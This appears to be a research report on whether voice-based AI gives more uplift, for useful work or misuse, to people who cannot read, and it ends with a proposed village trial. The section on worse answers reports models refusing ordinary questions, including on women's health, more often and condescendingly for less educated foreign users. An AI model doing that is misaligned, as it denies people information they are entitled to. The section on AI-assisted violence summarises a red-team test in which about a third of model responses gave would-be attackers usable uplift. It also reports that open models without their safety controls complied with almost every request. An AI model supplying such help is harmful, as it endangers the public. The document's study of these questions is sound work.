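In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued that schooling matters most when methods keep changing. People can learn a routine job once and keep doing it well, but to decide whether to try a new method, they have to understand information about it and tell promising ideas from bad ones. Educated farmers are better at this, so they take less risk by trying a new method early. A farmer with little schooling is wise to wait until more educated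 friends have succeeded with it.

In one of their models, a fixed share of the gap between the best available methods and the methods in use closes each year, and more schooling makes that share larger. The gap eventually settles at the yearly rate of improvement in the best methods divided by that share.

Suppose the best farming methods improve by 2% a year, and each year less educated farmers close 10% of their gap with the best methods while more educated farmers close 20% of theirs. The best methods will end up 20% ahead of the less educated farmers' methods and 10% ahead of the more educated farmers' methods, so the more educated farmers' methods will be about 9% better than the less educated farmers'. If the best methods improve by 6% a year instead, the gaps become 60% and 30%, and the more educated farmers' advantage grows to 23%.

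Nelson and Phelps wrote the model for whole economies, but applying it to two groups shows how AI could narrow or widen the gap between them. A voice agent that helped less educated farmers find and understand new methods could double their rate of catching up and close the gap. If AI also made methods change faster, schooling would become more valuable wherever farmers lacked that help.

The Green Revolution provides some of the best evidence for the theory. Rosenzweig (2010), in *Microeconomic Approaches to Development*, describes research with Andrew Foster that followed Indian farming households over 11 years, as high-yielding seeds became available. Before the new seeds arrived, farmers with primary schooling made about 10% more profit than farmers with similar assets but no schooling. By the end, the gap had grown to 40% in states where farming technology had advanced quickly, but had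 not changed in areas where the new seeds grew poorly. Schooling beyond the primary level made little difference.

If schooled farmers had an advantage only because they came from luckier families, that advantage should have been similar in both kinds of area. They might still have been more able to begin with, and ability may also raise profits more when methods change. The results also mainly concern men, although most adults who cannot read are women. In the same data, women's schooling had no significant effect on farm profits, with or without the new seeds.

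At first, educated farmers earned no more from the new seeds than other farmers. Their advantage appeared after some use and then shrank as everyone gained experience, so schooling seems to have helped them learn from their own results. A voice agent that only recited facts about a seed would not help in that way, but one that discussed the harvest with the farmer each year might come closer.

In a Kenyan experiment, by contrast, researchers subsidised a fixed dose of fertiliser for randomly chosen farmers, and the more educated farmers profited no more from it than the rest. Rosenzweig points out that the seeds were not new and the researchers had set the dose, so farmers had little to learn or get wrong. He concludes that schooling helps when people have to try a new method to understand it or could misuse it at great cost. If so, AI should narrow the gap most when it can give a complete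 instruction that works as given, and least when the user has to experiment.

### Help from someone who reads

A non-reader who lives with a reader can ask for help. In *On measuring literacy*, Basu and Foster (1998) describe a farming adviser who leaves a brochure about a new crop. A farmer who cannot read but has a literate daughter can still use it, while an "isolated" non-reader, with no reader in the household, may not be able to. The benefit of having a reader nearby is called proximate literacy, and Basu and Foster propose counting it when measuring how literate a region is. They expected their measure to predict the spread of farming technology better than the ordinary literacy rate does.

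Isolated non-readers, who live in households where no one can read, make up between 15% and 40% of people who cannot read, according to World Education Blog's *About 15-40% of illiterate people come from households in which no member can read* (2019). They tend to be older than other non-readers in richer countries such as Greece and Portugal, but younger in poorer countries, possibly because many older non-readers there live with educated children or grandchildren.

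Research on fertiliser in Ethiopia suggests that this kind of help matters. In *The role of education on the adoption of chemical fertiliser*, Asfaw and Admassie (2004) found that one person's schooling had a substantial effect on the rest of the household's decision to use fertiliser. Weir and Knight (2000) found that a household's education affected when it first used fertiliser more than whether it ever did, because less educated households copied the early users.

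Households with readers are probably also richer, so some of the apparent benefit of shared literacy may come from wealth. Help from readers is also limited, because a child of ten can read a leaflet aloud without understanding it, and a relative may be away or may be someone people really don't want to ask. People can copy how a neighbour uses fertiliser because they can see the field, but they would find it much harder to copy something that others do rarely or in secret.

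Proximate literacy, meaning having a reader at home, should usually reduce the uplift from voice, because it raises what non-readers can do without AI. Suppose a voice agent raised success by 20 percentage points among non-readers with no reader at home and by 10 points among the rest. The average gain for all non-readers would be 11.5 points if 15% of them had no reader at home, and 14 points if 40% did. If a relative already typed questions into a chatbot for the family, voice might add little except privacy.

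A household member who reads can make AI more useful by writing down the steps or comparing the answer with the label on a packet. Some households with a reader could therefore gain more from a voice agent than non-readers in households without one, even though they start from a better position.

### Menus, memory and numbers

Phone services often sort information into menus within menus. In *Some Evidence for Impact of Limited Education on Hierarchical User Interface Navigation*, Medhi Thies, Lakshmanan and colleagues tested whether people with little education could use such menus when the screen contained no text. The 60 participants came from low-income communities in India. Some saw 40 pictures on one screen, while others had to find the right picture through two or four levels of categories.

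Medhi Thies (2015) reports in *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* that the best readers found more items on a four-level menu, and found them faster, than the other readers did. The weakest readers did best with a single screen, where they gave more than twice as many correct answers as on the four-level menu, in half the time.

A phone screen cannot show 40 pictures at once, so *A Comparison of List vs. Hierarchical UIs on Mobile Phones* (Medhi, Toyama and colleagues, 2013) tested two ways of browsing them. Twenty adults with no schooling used either a seven-page list or a four-level menu. The list group found every item, in an average of 25 seconds. The menu group found 80% of the items and took 65.5 seconds for each one they found. Some people in the menu group tapped unrelated pictures, apparently at random, and others forgot how to go back.

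An automated phone line can have the same nested menus, without pictures to help. Callers to a voice agent can say what they want instead, so difficulty with menus is a poor reason to expect low uplift from AI.

Adding speech to an older kind of interface helped much less. VideoKheti, an Indian app for finding farming videos, combined pictures and sound with speech recognition for fewer than 100 words. Farmers with about ten years of schooling used it far more successfully than those with less than three. The less educated farmers had trouble understanding and remembering their tasks, using the app's vocabulary and following its categories. Speech did help them choose among 22 crops, because they could say the crop's name. Current language models accept people's own words, which should reduce the vocabulary problem but would not help anyone remember a task.

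Remembering is harder when a person cannot make notes. Medhi Thies reviews research, mostly from North America and Western Europe, in which people with little schooling did worse on several mental tasks, including repeating invented words. A caller who hears the name of an unfamiliar medicine faces much the same task, and must also remember the name until they reach the pharmacy.

Another experiment tested whether people could apply an instruction to a slightly different situation. Researchers in India showed 56 people a video about using a vacuum cleaner and then gave them cleaning and maintenance tasks. Both readers and non-readers did better when the task matched the video, and readers outperformed non-readers throughout. Seeing a second model of vacuum cleaner in the video helped readers with unfamiliar tasks but did not measurably help non-readers. Medhi Thies suggests that the extra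 example may have overloaded them.

AI could reduce this difficulty by giving instructions for the user's own machine, which a recording made for thousands of people cannot do. But it would need an accurate description or a clear picture of the machine to avoid mistakes like the non-existent red button at Los Alamos.

None of these experiments measured how much of a long spoken answer people remember, but participants' difficulty with memory tasks suggests that a voice agent should give one step at a time and let people call back for the next. This would work better for someone planting maize over several weeks than for someone who needs both hands to finish a job quickly.

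The evidence on numbers is more encouraging, though there is less of it. Most participants in the Indian studies could read numbers of up to three digits, and all 20 adults in the phone experiment could recognise numerals. In an automated phone survey of low-income job seekers, about 4% of the recorded answers were wrong. The errors were in open-ended answers and multi-digit numbers, with none in the multiple-choice questions.

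Reading "250" on a bag is much easier than working out the dose for half an acre from instructions written for a hectare. A voice agent can do that calculation and check it, but it cannot tell whether the caller has overestimated the size of the field or will measure the dose with the wrong cup.

### Judging an answer

Nelson and Phelps's argument also applies to AI advice, since a person who can tell good suggestions from bad ones loses less by trying them. Evidence on how this ability varies with schooling is mostly indirect. In Argentina, less educated participants were more likely to copy the assistant's draft in full, which was sensible because the draft was usually good. Their copying does not show whether they would have noticed a bad draft.

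Non-readers have fewer ways to check an answer because they cannot consult a manual or website. Asking the same system again is a weak test, since it may repeat its mistake. They can ask someone else, try the advice on a small plot first or compare it with their own experience. An experienced herder may recognise bad advice about goats at once, while a graduate who has never kept animals would have to look it up. Schooling therefore probably matters most for judging advice on unfamiliar subjects and for noticing mistakes that take a long time to show.

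### Is schooling the cause?

The people who did badly in these experiments were often poor, older or unused to being tested, so lack of schooling may not explain all the difference. Medhi Thies, Lakshmanan and colleagues recruited only from low-income communities, which makes poverty a less likely explanation for their results. In the VideoKheti study, however, the more educated farmers were also younger.

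Reasoning ability is harder to separate from schooling. The 60 participants in the menu experiment also took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Better readers tended to score higher on it, and both reading and Raven's scores predicted how well people used the menus. School may have taught participants to reason in this way, or people who were already good at it may have stayed in school longer. Better readers may also have been more used to taking tests.

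Some Vai people in Liberia learn to read and write at home, so studying them can help separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. One such study, as Medhi Thies summarises it, linked some mental skills to literacy itself and not necessarily to formal schooling. This is a reason not to treat people who cannot read and people who never went to school as the same group, although in most countries the two overlap heavily.

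Some failures came from the test itself, as several people who struggled with the picture menus had not realised they were supposed to apply what they had seen in the instructional video. The adults in the phone experiment had never used a touch screen, and the experiment included no literate adults for comparison. Medhi and colleagues say that literate people might also have done poorly with the menu, and that they could not tell whether poor memory, inattention, misunderstanding or mental effort was the cause.

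Embarrassment can also be mistaken for inability. In the Pakistani trial with health workers, those who read poorly said speech was harder to use than the keypad, even though they did better with speech on average. When they could not understand the system's language, they hesitated to speak for fear of showing their confusion in public, but they still pressed keys, which was more discreet. People might manage better alone with a phone than with a researcher watching.

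If unfamiliarity explains most of the gap, a few weeks of practice could close much of it, as happened with callers to Polly. The gap will last longer if it reflects skills that take years of school to develop. The existing experiments, mostly short and small, cannot show how much each cause contributes.

### Worse answers for some users

Two people who ask the same question may not get equally good answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from early 2024. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. Of the questions, 817 targeted common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

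The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly when the biographies differed in education and country but were otherwise very similar.

| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
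| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower with the less educated Iranian's biography than with no biography. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so education cannot explain most of its decline. With another set of less educated users, GPT-4's accuracy fell by a small but statistically significant two or three points.

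On the questions about misconceptions, all three models also did significantly worse for users described as non-native English speakers than when given no biography. The largest drop overall was for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. The topics it refused to discuss with less educated users from Iran or Russia included weapons, drugs, nuclear power and women's health. A model that behaved this way would reduce uplift for misuse among these users, but it would also deny women ordinary information about their health.

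The biographies give a model more information about a user than it normally has. Few people begin a question by describing their education, and GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies from a request for someone "very uneducated", which makes caricature likely. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can collect similar details, and models can infer some of them from how a person writes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also cite research from 2025 that found a general loss of quality when models had personal information about real ChatGPT users.

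The three models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the answers people get in late 2026. The large difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus shows that the problem was avoidable even in 2024. One possible cause is training on human ratings, if raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs. Developers can change how they train models, but they will notice the problem only if they test with different kinds of users.

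Voice may reveal personal details that a typed question would not. In Holtermann and colleagues' test of models available in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest gender bias. Its odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. With written input, the ratio was 1.3.

The models that were best at recognising a speaker's gender also tended to be the most biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified gender correctly 99% of the time, while models that were poor at this showed almost no bias. Improving this ability could therefore make unequal treatment worse unless developers address the bias directly. Changing the pitch of the recordings changed the amount of bias, so developers have some ways to do this. Voice tended to increase bias, but GPT-4o Audio, which declined to guess a speaker's gender, was the exception.

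Accent and vocabulary can suggest someone's schooling as well as their gender, so a model might give a worse answer to a person who sounds uneducated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used typed questions, and Holtermann and colleagues measured stereotypes rather than whether answers were correct, so neither team tested this.

Some people may avoid voice systems if they know about such inferences. In Holtermann and colleagues' American survey, 43% of people who had never used a chatbot were strongly concerned about systems inferring personal attributes, compared with 8% of daily users.

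### Languages with little training data

Language could matter more than any of these biases. Models do best in languages that are common online and are considerably less accurate in many others, according to 2025 benchmark studies cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026). Countries where people mainly speak languages that models handle poorly also have AI adoption rates 20% lower than their wealth, demographics and internet access would predict.

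Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations that people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. English was strongly overrepresented in Asia and Africa, and the languages that models handled worst were particularly underrepresented. When a chatbot struggles with Hausa or Khmer, a student who learned English at school can switch to English, but most non-readers cannot and would have to accept the worse answers or stop using the chatbot.

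The sample included only people with at least five conversations, and schoolwork was the main use for most users in two-thirds of the countries. The records therefore provide little evidence about people who never went to school. They also show which languages people chose but not how good the answers were. The models behind Copilot have changed a great deal since 2024.

Voice interfaces can also misrecognize speech, which caused errors in the *FormBharo* tests even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. Smaller languages have fewer recordings for developers to train on, so their speakers may wait longer for systems that can recognize their speech.

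### What better models could remove

Developers can remove many of these obstacles without changing anything about the user. They can replace menus with conversation, record more dialects and test whether answers get worse for people who sound less educated. Progress will probably be slowest in languages with few speakers and little funding, where even a better general model may have too little speech to learn from.

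Models can only partly make up for limited memory and numeracy. A good voice agent could break a job into short steps, do the arithmetic and call back to ask how it went. It might provide some of what schooling gave Indian farmers, by helping people learn from their own results. This depends on users reporting those results accurately and on the service staying available long enough to be useful.

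Better advice will not supply land, tools, money or practical skill. It also cannot give people who can't read an independent way to check what the system said. As models make fewer mistakes, people will need to check them less often, but they may also trust them more. Someone who has heard 50 good answers has little reason to doubt the next one. If that answer is wrong and no one at home can read, they may find out only after acting on it.

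## Whether people who cannot read are a likely source of misuse

People who cannot read are rare in the best-known records of violent groups. They made up less than 2% of the foreign recruits in leaked Islamic State files, and researchers found none among the dead Hezbollah fighters whose schooling they could trace. But these records cover people whom a group accepted, so they are much weaker evidence about people who wanted to do harm and lacked the means, the people for whom uplift would matter most.

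Nothing in this evidence suggests that being unable to read makes someone more likely to want to hurt others. The case for worrying about non-readers has to rest on how many there are and on their lack of means to do harm. That case differs between fraud and mass-casualty attacks because fraud takes less skill and involves far more people.

### Schooling in violent groups

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, compared 129 dead members of Hezbollah's military wing with Lebanese people in the same age range. They knew the schooling of 78 of the fighters, none of whom was illiterate. In the population, 6% were illiterate, so a random sample of 78 people would have included about five. About 47% of the fighters had reached at least secondary school, compared with 38% of the population.

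Not all the fighters were well schooled, though. Among them, 22% could read and write but apparently had no primary schooling, compared with 7% of the population. When people who could not read are included, 22% of fighters and 13% of the population had not reached primary school. The group may have wanted people who could read without caring much where they had learned. Krueger and Malečková call their findings suggestive rather than definitive, and the link between schooling and membership was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for where people lived.

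Engineers are the best-known example of educated extremists. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had an engineering background. They began with a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and could trace the education of 284. Of those, 69% had at least started higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12% in the Arab world in the 1980s. Of the 178 whose subject they knew, 44% had studied engineering.

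Leaders are better documented than foot soldiers, so the real share of graduates was probably lower. It would still be 49% if none of the other 120 people had gone to university. However, the researchers could confirm higher education for only 33 of the 265 people linked to plots in Western countries.

The two researchers found no evidence that groups recruit engineers for their technical skills. A few specialists usually do the technical work, and many engineers in these groups had jobs that did not use their training. The researchers think a combination of mindset and poor career prospects explains the pattern better. If they are right, making technical information easier to get would do little to change who joins.

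The largest set of records comes from the Islamic State, which interviewed foreigners as they arrived in Syria in 2013 and 2014. The World Bank's *MENA Economic Monitor* (2016) analysed leaked files on 3,803 of them. At least 69% reported a secondary education, 15% had left school before that stage, and less than 2% were illiterate. Recruits from the Middle East, North Africa, and South and East Asia were significantly more educated than others their age in those regions, while European recruits were about as educated as other people from their countries.

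*Unemployment and Violent Extremism* (Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) reports that the files contain levels of schooling, so "illiterate" probably means that a recruit reported no education. Some of these recruits may have been able to read, and some with a few years of primary school may not have been. The published shares also add up to no more than 86%, presumably because the other recruits' schooling is missing. If none of those others could read, which is unlikely, non-readers would be about a sixth of the total. The World Bank also warns that recruits may have exaggerated their education.

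### Who the records leave out

Groups choose their members. A Hamas leader quoted by Krueger and Malečková complained that so many young men wanted to go on suicide missions that it was hard to select only a few. Krueger and Malečková suggest that groups may prefer educated applicants because schooling signals commitment and the ability to prepare for a task and carry it out. About a fifth of the Hezbollah fighters had attended the organisation's own schools, and a group that recruits in schools will reach few people who never attended one.

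This kind of selection hides the people who matter most here, those who wanted to take part in an attack but were turned away for lack of education. They had the intent but lacked the means, and a voice agent might give them some of the instruction that the group gave to others. Nobody knows how many there are, because groups don't publish lists of rejected applicants.

Opinion polls avoid this problem, though they measure attitudes instead of plans. In December 2001, during the second intifada, pollsters interviewed 1,357 Palestinian adults face to face, so people who could not read could take part. Support for armed attacks on Israeli targets was high at every level of schooling but lowest among illiterate people. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 46 percentage points in that group and by 68 points among people with more than a secondary education. However, very few people who approve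 of violence in a war ever commit any, and the results may be specific to that conflict.

Foreign recruits are also a poor guide to local fighters. They needed enough money to reach Syria and enough knowledge of the wider world to decide to go. A farmer who joins the armed group that controls his district does not need a passport or an airline ticket, and may not have much choice. Abdel Jelil and colleagues found only 32 Iraqis and 43 Syrians in the files, far too few to be everyone who joined from those countries. They left both groups out of their analysis.

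Unemployment can be related differently to local and foreign recruitment. Abdel Jelil and colleagues found that countries near Syria supplied more foreign recruits from education groups with higher unemployment. Earlier research in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines had linked higher unemployment to less local violence, possibly because governments could buy information about insurgents more cheaply where people were short of money. Schooling could also affect local and foreign recruitment differently.

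Evidence on local insurgencies is thin. Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues note in *Is Education Haram?* that relatively little of the research on the insurgency in northeast Nigeria deals with education, even though the name Boko Haram refers to hostility to Western schooling. Their study draws on 18 interviews and group conversations with former members, which can explain people's attitudes to school but not what share of fighters can read. Some people in the region learn to read in Qur'anic schools, so a fighter without Western schooling may still be able to read.

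Researchers disagree about how education affects participation even in international terrorism. Bhatia and Ghanem (2016), in *How do education and unemployment affect support for violent extremism*, cite work by Azam and Thelen that found that high levels of education discourage people from taking part. Comparisons between countries don't settle the question. Krueger and Malečková compared 129 countries and found that a country's illiteracy rate did not significantly predict how many international attacks its citizens carried out, after accounting for income, civil liberties and religion.

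These gaps matter because a group's total contribution to misuse depends on how many of its members would try. If non-readers were 2% of the people attempting a given kind of attack, their success rate would have to rise by 49 times as many percentage points as the readers' rate to produce as many extra successes. If they were 12%, which is their share of the world's adults, it would have to rise by about seven times as many. In a local insurgency where half the fighters could not read, an equal rise would be enough.

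Most of this evidence is about shootings and bombings. People who carry out attacks that depend on advanced science are probably even more educated, as those who expect trained users to gain first have argued. People who cannot read would also need a minimum level of practical skill, which a spoken explanation may not lower by much.

Very few people in any population want to kill on a large scale, which also bears on whether companies should withhold voice access from adults with limited literacy. At one in a million, the rate used in the argument over expert uplift, about 740 of the world's 739 million such adults would want to. Withholding voice access from the whole group would deny its benefits to about 739 million others in order to slow down those 740, most of whom would probably fail anyway.

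### Fraud and other common crime

Krueger and Malečková report, however, that people with less education or lower wages are more likely to commit property crime, whereas researchers typically find violent crime to be unrelated to economic opportunity. They cite mostly American studies, in which people with little education have usually left high school early but can read. The studies therefore support a link between property crime and poor prospects, but are only weak evidence about illiteracy.

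In the economic model behind this research, people compare what they could earn from crime with what they could earn from legal work, after allowing for the risk and severity of punishment and their own moral discomfort. A voice agent could raise a trader's earnings from crime by helping to write fraudulent messages, or from legal work by helping to keep accounts or find a job. It is not known which effect is larger for people who cannot read.

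Voice access could plausibly give non-readers more uplift for fraud than for any other crime. Fraud can involve few physical steps, and a system that turns a spoken request into a polished written message removes the need to write. AI would add less to telephone fraud, which people could already commit without reading. A fraudster also has to find victims, receive the money and avoid being caught, and better messages help with only part of that.

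Organisations also commit much online fraud. Digital Watch's *Interpol warns AI is increasing scale and accessibility of cybercrime* describes scams as increasingly industrialised and spread across several platforms. Such organisations can hire literate people or use software to write their messages, so they have little need of a voice interface for staff who cannot read. No known source gives the share of people committing AI-assisted fraud who read poorly, and this may be hard to study because many offenders work from other countries and are never identified.

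A single fraud does far less damage than a mass-casualty attack, but frauds are so much more common that small changes in who can commit them could add up. If voice access brought in many new offenders, each stealing small sums, police would see complaints rise but might not be able to tell whether the offenders could read.

Discussions of AI mention non-readers much more often as farmers, patients and small traders whom it could help than as people who might misuse it. Non-readers could also be victims of misuse. A fraudulent text message is harmless to someone who cannot read it, unless a relative reads it out, but a fluent phone call in their own language could deceive them directly, and they would find it harder to check. Better speech technology would let a non-reader ask for advice on a sick goat, but it would also let a fraudster in another country call thousands of non-readers at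 once.

### Cases of AI-assisted violence

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise in terrorist plots and attacks involving AI. An incident tracker kept by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism contained more than 30 public cases by July 2026, according to the crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag. There is no known breakdown of these cases by the users' education or ability to read.

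GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses five cases from 2025 and 2026: bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, a school stabbing in Finland, a knife attack in Israel and a school shooting in Canada. Nearly all adults in these countries can read, which hints that the attackers could too. But police there can often search a suspect's phone and journalists report what they find, so similar cases elsewhere may never enter a public list.

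GNET argues that conversational AI can shape a person's grievances and intentions as well as supply information. If so, it could change how many people intend harm, and a voice agent could influence people who cannot read written propaganda. But radio, sermons and videos can already do this, and nobody has shown that conversations with AI affect people who cannot read more than these media do.

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on terrorists' real uses of AI. It reports that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable uplift, and that open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. The test had no human users or control group, so it did not measure uplift as randomised trials do, and it cannot show whether an answer would be as useful to someone who never went to school as to a graduate.

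The most relevant case comes from northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. They described using chatbots for planning, weapons help, security and reviews of past missions. One former member told her that people could type a question or ask it aloud, according to ADF Magazine, a defence publication of the US military's Africa Command.

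That remark is the only known evidence that speech has played any part in an armed group's misuse of AI. It shows that voice was available, but not how often members used it or whether they did so because they could not read. Someone who reads well may still prefer to speak, especially on a phone. No known account of the study describes the chatbot users' schooling.

The interviews are also weak evidence about how much AI helped. Former members may misremember what they did or exaggerate their group's abilities, and there is no comparison with what the group would have achieved without AI. The interviews are better evidence about how the group organised its use of AI, because several people could describe that independently.

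### One reader can serve a whole group

The Nigerian factions had dedicated units for AI and organised training, Juelich told AFP, as reported in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that foreign operatives trained members to use chatbots on laptops. Once a unit like this has an answer, its members can explain it to other fighters in person, so being unable to read puts a fighter at little disadvantage.

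A group therefore needs only one trusted member who reads well enough to use a typed chatbot. Suppose 70% of potential recruits cannot read and a group picks its members at random. About 17% of groups of five would have no reader, and only 3% of groups of ten. If 12% cannot read, about one in 40,000 groups of five would have no reader. People tend to recruit relatives and neighbours, who often have similar schooling, so groups without a reader are probably more common than these estimates. But a group that needs a reader can look for one.

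People who cannot read also take much less risk when they ask a fellow group member to read for them, because that member already knows the plan. The privacy of a voice agent is therefore worth less to them.

Voice would probably still give groups some uplift, though much less than it would give a non-reader working alone. A fighter far from the specialists could save time by asking a question directly instead of waiting for someone to pass it on. Voice could also help when a group's only reader is absent, arrested or dead, or when the reader misunderstands a technical answer or explains it badly.

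Voice would make the most difference to someone who cannot read, wants to do serious harm and has no accomplice who reads. Many attackers work alone. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counted 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and found that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups. Nearly all adults there can read, so the figures are weak evidence of how people organise violence in places where many cannot.

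## How uplift among people who cannot read could be measured

A trial with about 1,900 adults in 77 villages could show whether a voice agent gives non-readers more uplift than readers. It could use the short reading test already included in household surveys, and the methods medical researchers already use to get informed consent from people who cannot read a form. The tasks would have to be harmless, so the results would be better evidence about useful work than about misuse.

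### Testing who can read

Interviewers in UNICEF's household surveys show people a card with a short sentence, such as "Farming is hard work", and ask them to read it aloud. *Questionnaire Text*, IPUMS MICS's collection of the surveys' questions, lists three main results: the person reads the whole sentence, only parts of it, or none of it. Interviewer instructions published by the World Bank call for a different sentence for each person in a household, because someone who overheard the first could repeat it.

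Years of schooling are a poor substitute for a reading test. Among women who had completed six years of school, only 10% in Nigeria could read a simple sentence, compared with more than 90% in Rwanda, according to Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2020). India's national health survey does not test people who report a secondary education, and Data For India's *How India measures literacy* warns that the survey may miss some who cannot read. An uplift trial should test every participant's reading, regardless of the schooling they report.

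Because some participants will have to type to a chatbot, people who pass the card test should also read a short message and answer a question about it. People who fail should try again in any other language they speak, and staff should check their eyesight, since older participants may only need glasses. The main comparison would be clearer without people who can read only part of a sentence.

Readers and non-readers should come from the same villages and be similar in age and occupation. The trial could then measure the uplift in each group, but it could not show that reading caused the difference, because readers have usually had more schooling. Researchers could partly solve this problem in Nigeria, where so many women finished six years of school without learning to read that a trial could recruit readers and non-readers with equal schooling.

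### Five groups

| Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-readers | Usual sources | Usual sources and a voice agent |
| Readers | Usual sources | Usual sources and the same voice agent |
| More readers | – | Usual sources and the same model, by text |

Researchers can separate the effect of voice from the effect of who is using it by including readers who type. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.9 standard deviations among readers who type, 0.7 among readers who speak and 0.4 among non-readers, who also speak. Voice then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 gap between readers who type and non-readers, and differences between readers and non-readers account for the other 0.3. This assumes that voice reduces the gain as much for non-readers as for readers, which nobody can check because non-readers cannot type.

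"Usual sources" means whatever people would use at home, including radio, narrated videos, relatives and neighbours. Participants need enough time to use them, so the researchers could set a task in the evening and collect the result the next day. The researchers should also record who helped. Some people in the control group may already use AI, and banning it would make the comparison less realistic. It would be better to ask them afterwards whether they used it, and to promise that they will be paid even if they say yes. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend a similar "amnesty" for participants who break the rules.

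Neighbours share phones and advice, so if half a village had the agent, the other half would soon be using it too. Researchers should therefore assign whole villages to have the agent or not. This is practical at the scale needed. *Learning without Teachers?*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial of phone-based literacy lessons in Niger that assigns 105 villages this way.

### Tasks that need no reading

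A good task has a physical result that anyone can check, such as whether a lamp lights. Participants might assemble a low-voltage solar lamp, find the fault in a hand pump, or adjust a garden sprayer filled with plain water to cover a marked strip evenly. A recording in the local language would explain the goal, and the parts would have colours or shapes instead of labels. Someone who does not know which villages have the agent could score the finished work, as Kelly and colleagues recommend.

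A trial cannot measure uplift if nobody can do the task even with AI, or if everybody can do it without. Cruces and colleagues avoided this in Argentina by piloting and adjusting their tasks until they were hard for less educated people but still possible without AI. A village trial could aim for non-readers in the control group to complete about a third of the steps on average. Scoring each step separately would also show where people get stuck.

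The tasks should vary in length, perhaps from two practical steps to ten. If errors accumulate from step to step, non-readers should do worse relative to readers as the tasks get longer. Participants should do at least one task without help from other people, to measure the uplift for non-readers who have no reader to ask.

### How many people

The Argentine experiment found that AI raised less educated people's scores by 0.408 standard deviations more than better educated people's. A study comparing non-readers with readers could therefore reasonably aim to detect a difference of 0.4, although the true difference could be larger, smaller or reversed. Researchers should divide both groups' scores by the same standard deviation so that the gains are comparable. For a task that about half of people complete, 0.4 standard deviations is 20 percentage points.

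The difference in uplift is calculated from four averages, one for each of the main groups. With *n* people in each group, its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is 2/√*n* standard deviations. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level if the difference is 2.8 times the standard error. For a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, 2.8 × 2/√*n* must equal 0.4, which requires 196 people in each group, or 784 in total.

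Assigning whole villages can raise this number, because people in the same village tend to get similar scores. They may share a dialect, a repair shop and a knowledgeable neighbour. If the correlation between their scores is 0.05 and each village supplies 20 people, the usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The study would then need about 1,530 people in 77 villages.

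That correction overstates the sample needed if every village has both readers and non-readers. *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Yang, Diniz and colleagues, 2025) proves that the correlation does not increase the necessary sample when the proportion of readers is the same in every village. Anything that helps the whole village helps both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

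| Design | People in the four main groups |
|---|---|
| Individual assignment | 784 |
| Village assignment, only readers or only non-readers in each village | 1,530 |
| Village assignment, half readers and half non-readers in each village | 745 |
| Individual assignment, stricter significance threshold (0.5%) | 1,330 |
| Individual assignment, difference of 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 3,136 |

Recruiting 1,530 people, with non-readers making up half the participants in each village, still has good reasons behind it. Yang and colleagues' model assumes that readers' advantage over non-readers without AI is the same everywhere. If that advantage varied between villages with a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial of 745 people would have a little over a 70% chance of detecting the difference in uplift, while a trial of 1,530 would have about a 95% chance. The larger trial would also have about an 80%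 chance of meeting the 0.5% threshold that Kelly and colleagues want for new claims about AI. Among non-readers alone, it could detect an uplift as small as about 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for the smaller trial.

Including readers who type would add about 380 people, ten in each village with the agent. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between typing and speaking.

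A typical uplift study has far less power to detect a difference between subgroups. With 110 participants, the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, a study would have an 18% chance of detecting a difference in uplift of 0.4 between readers and non-readers, even if half the participants were non-readers. An estimate would have to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate would exaggerate a true difference of 0.4.

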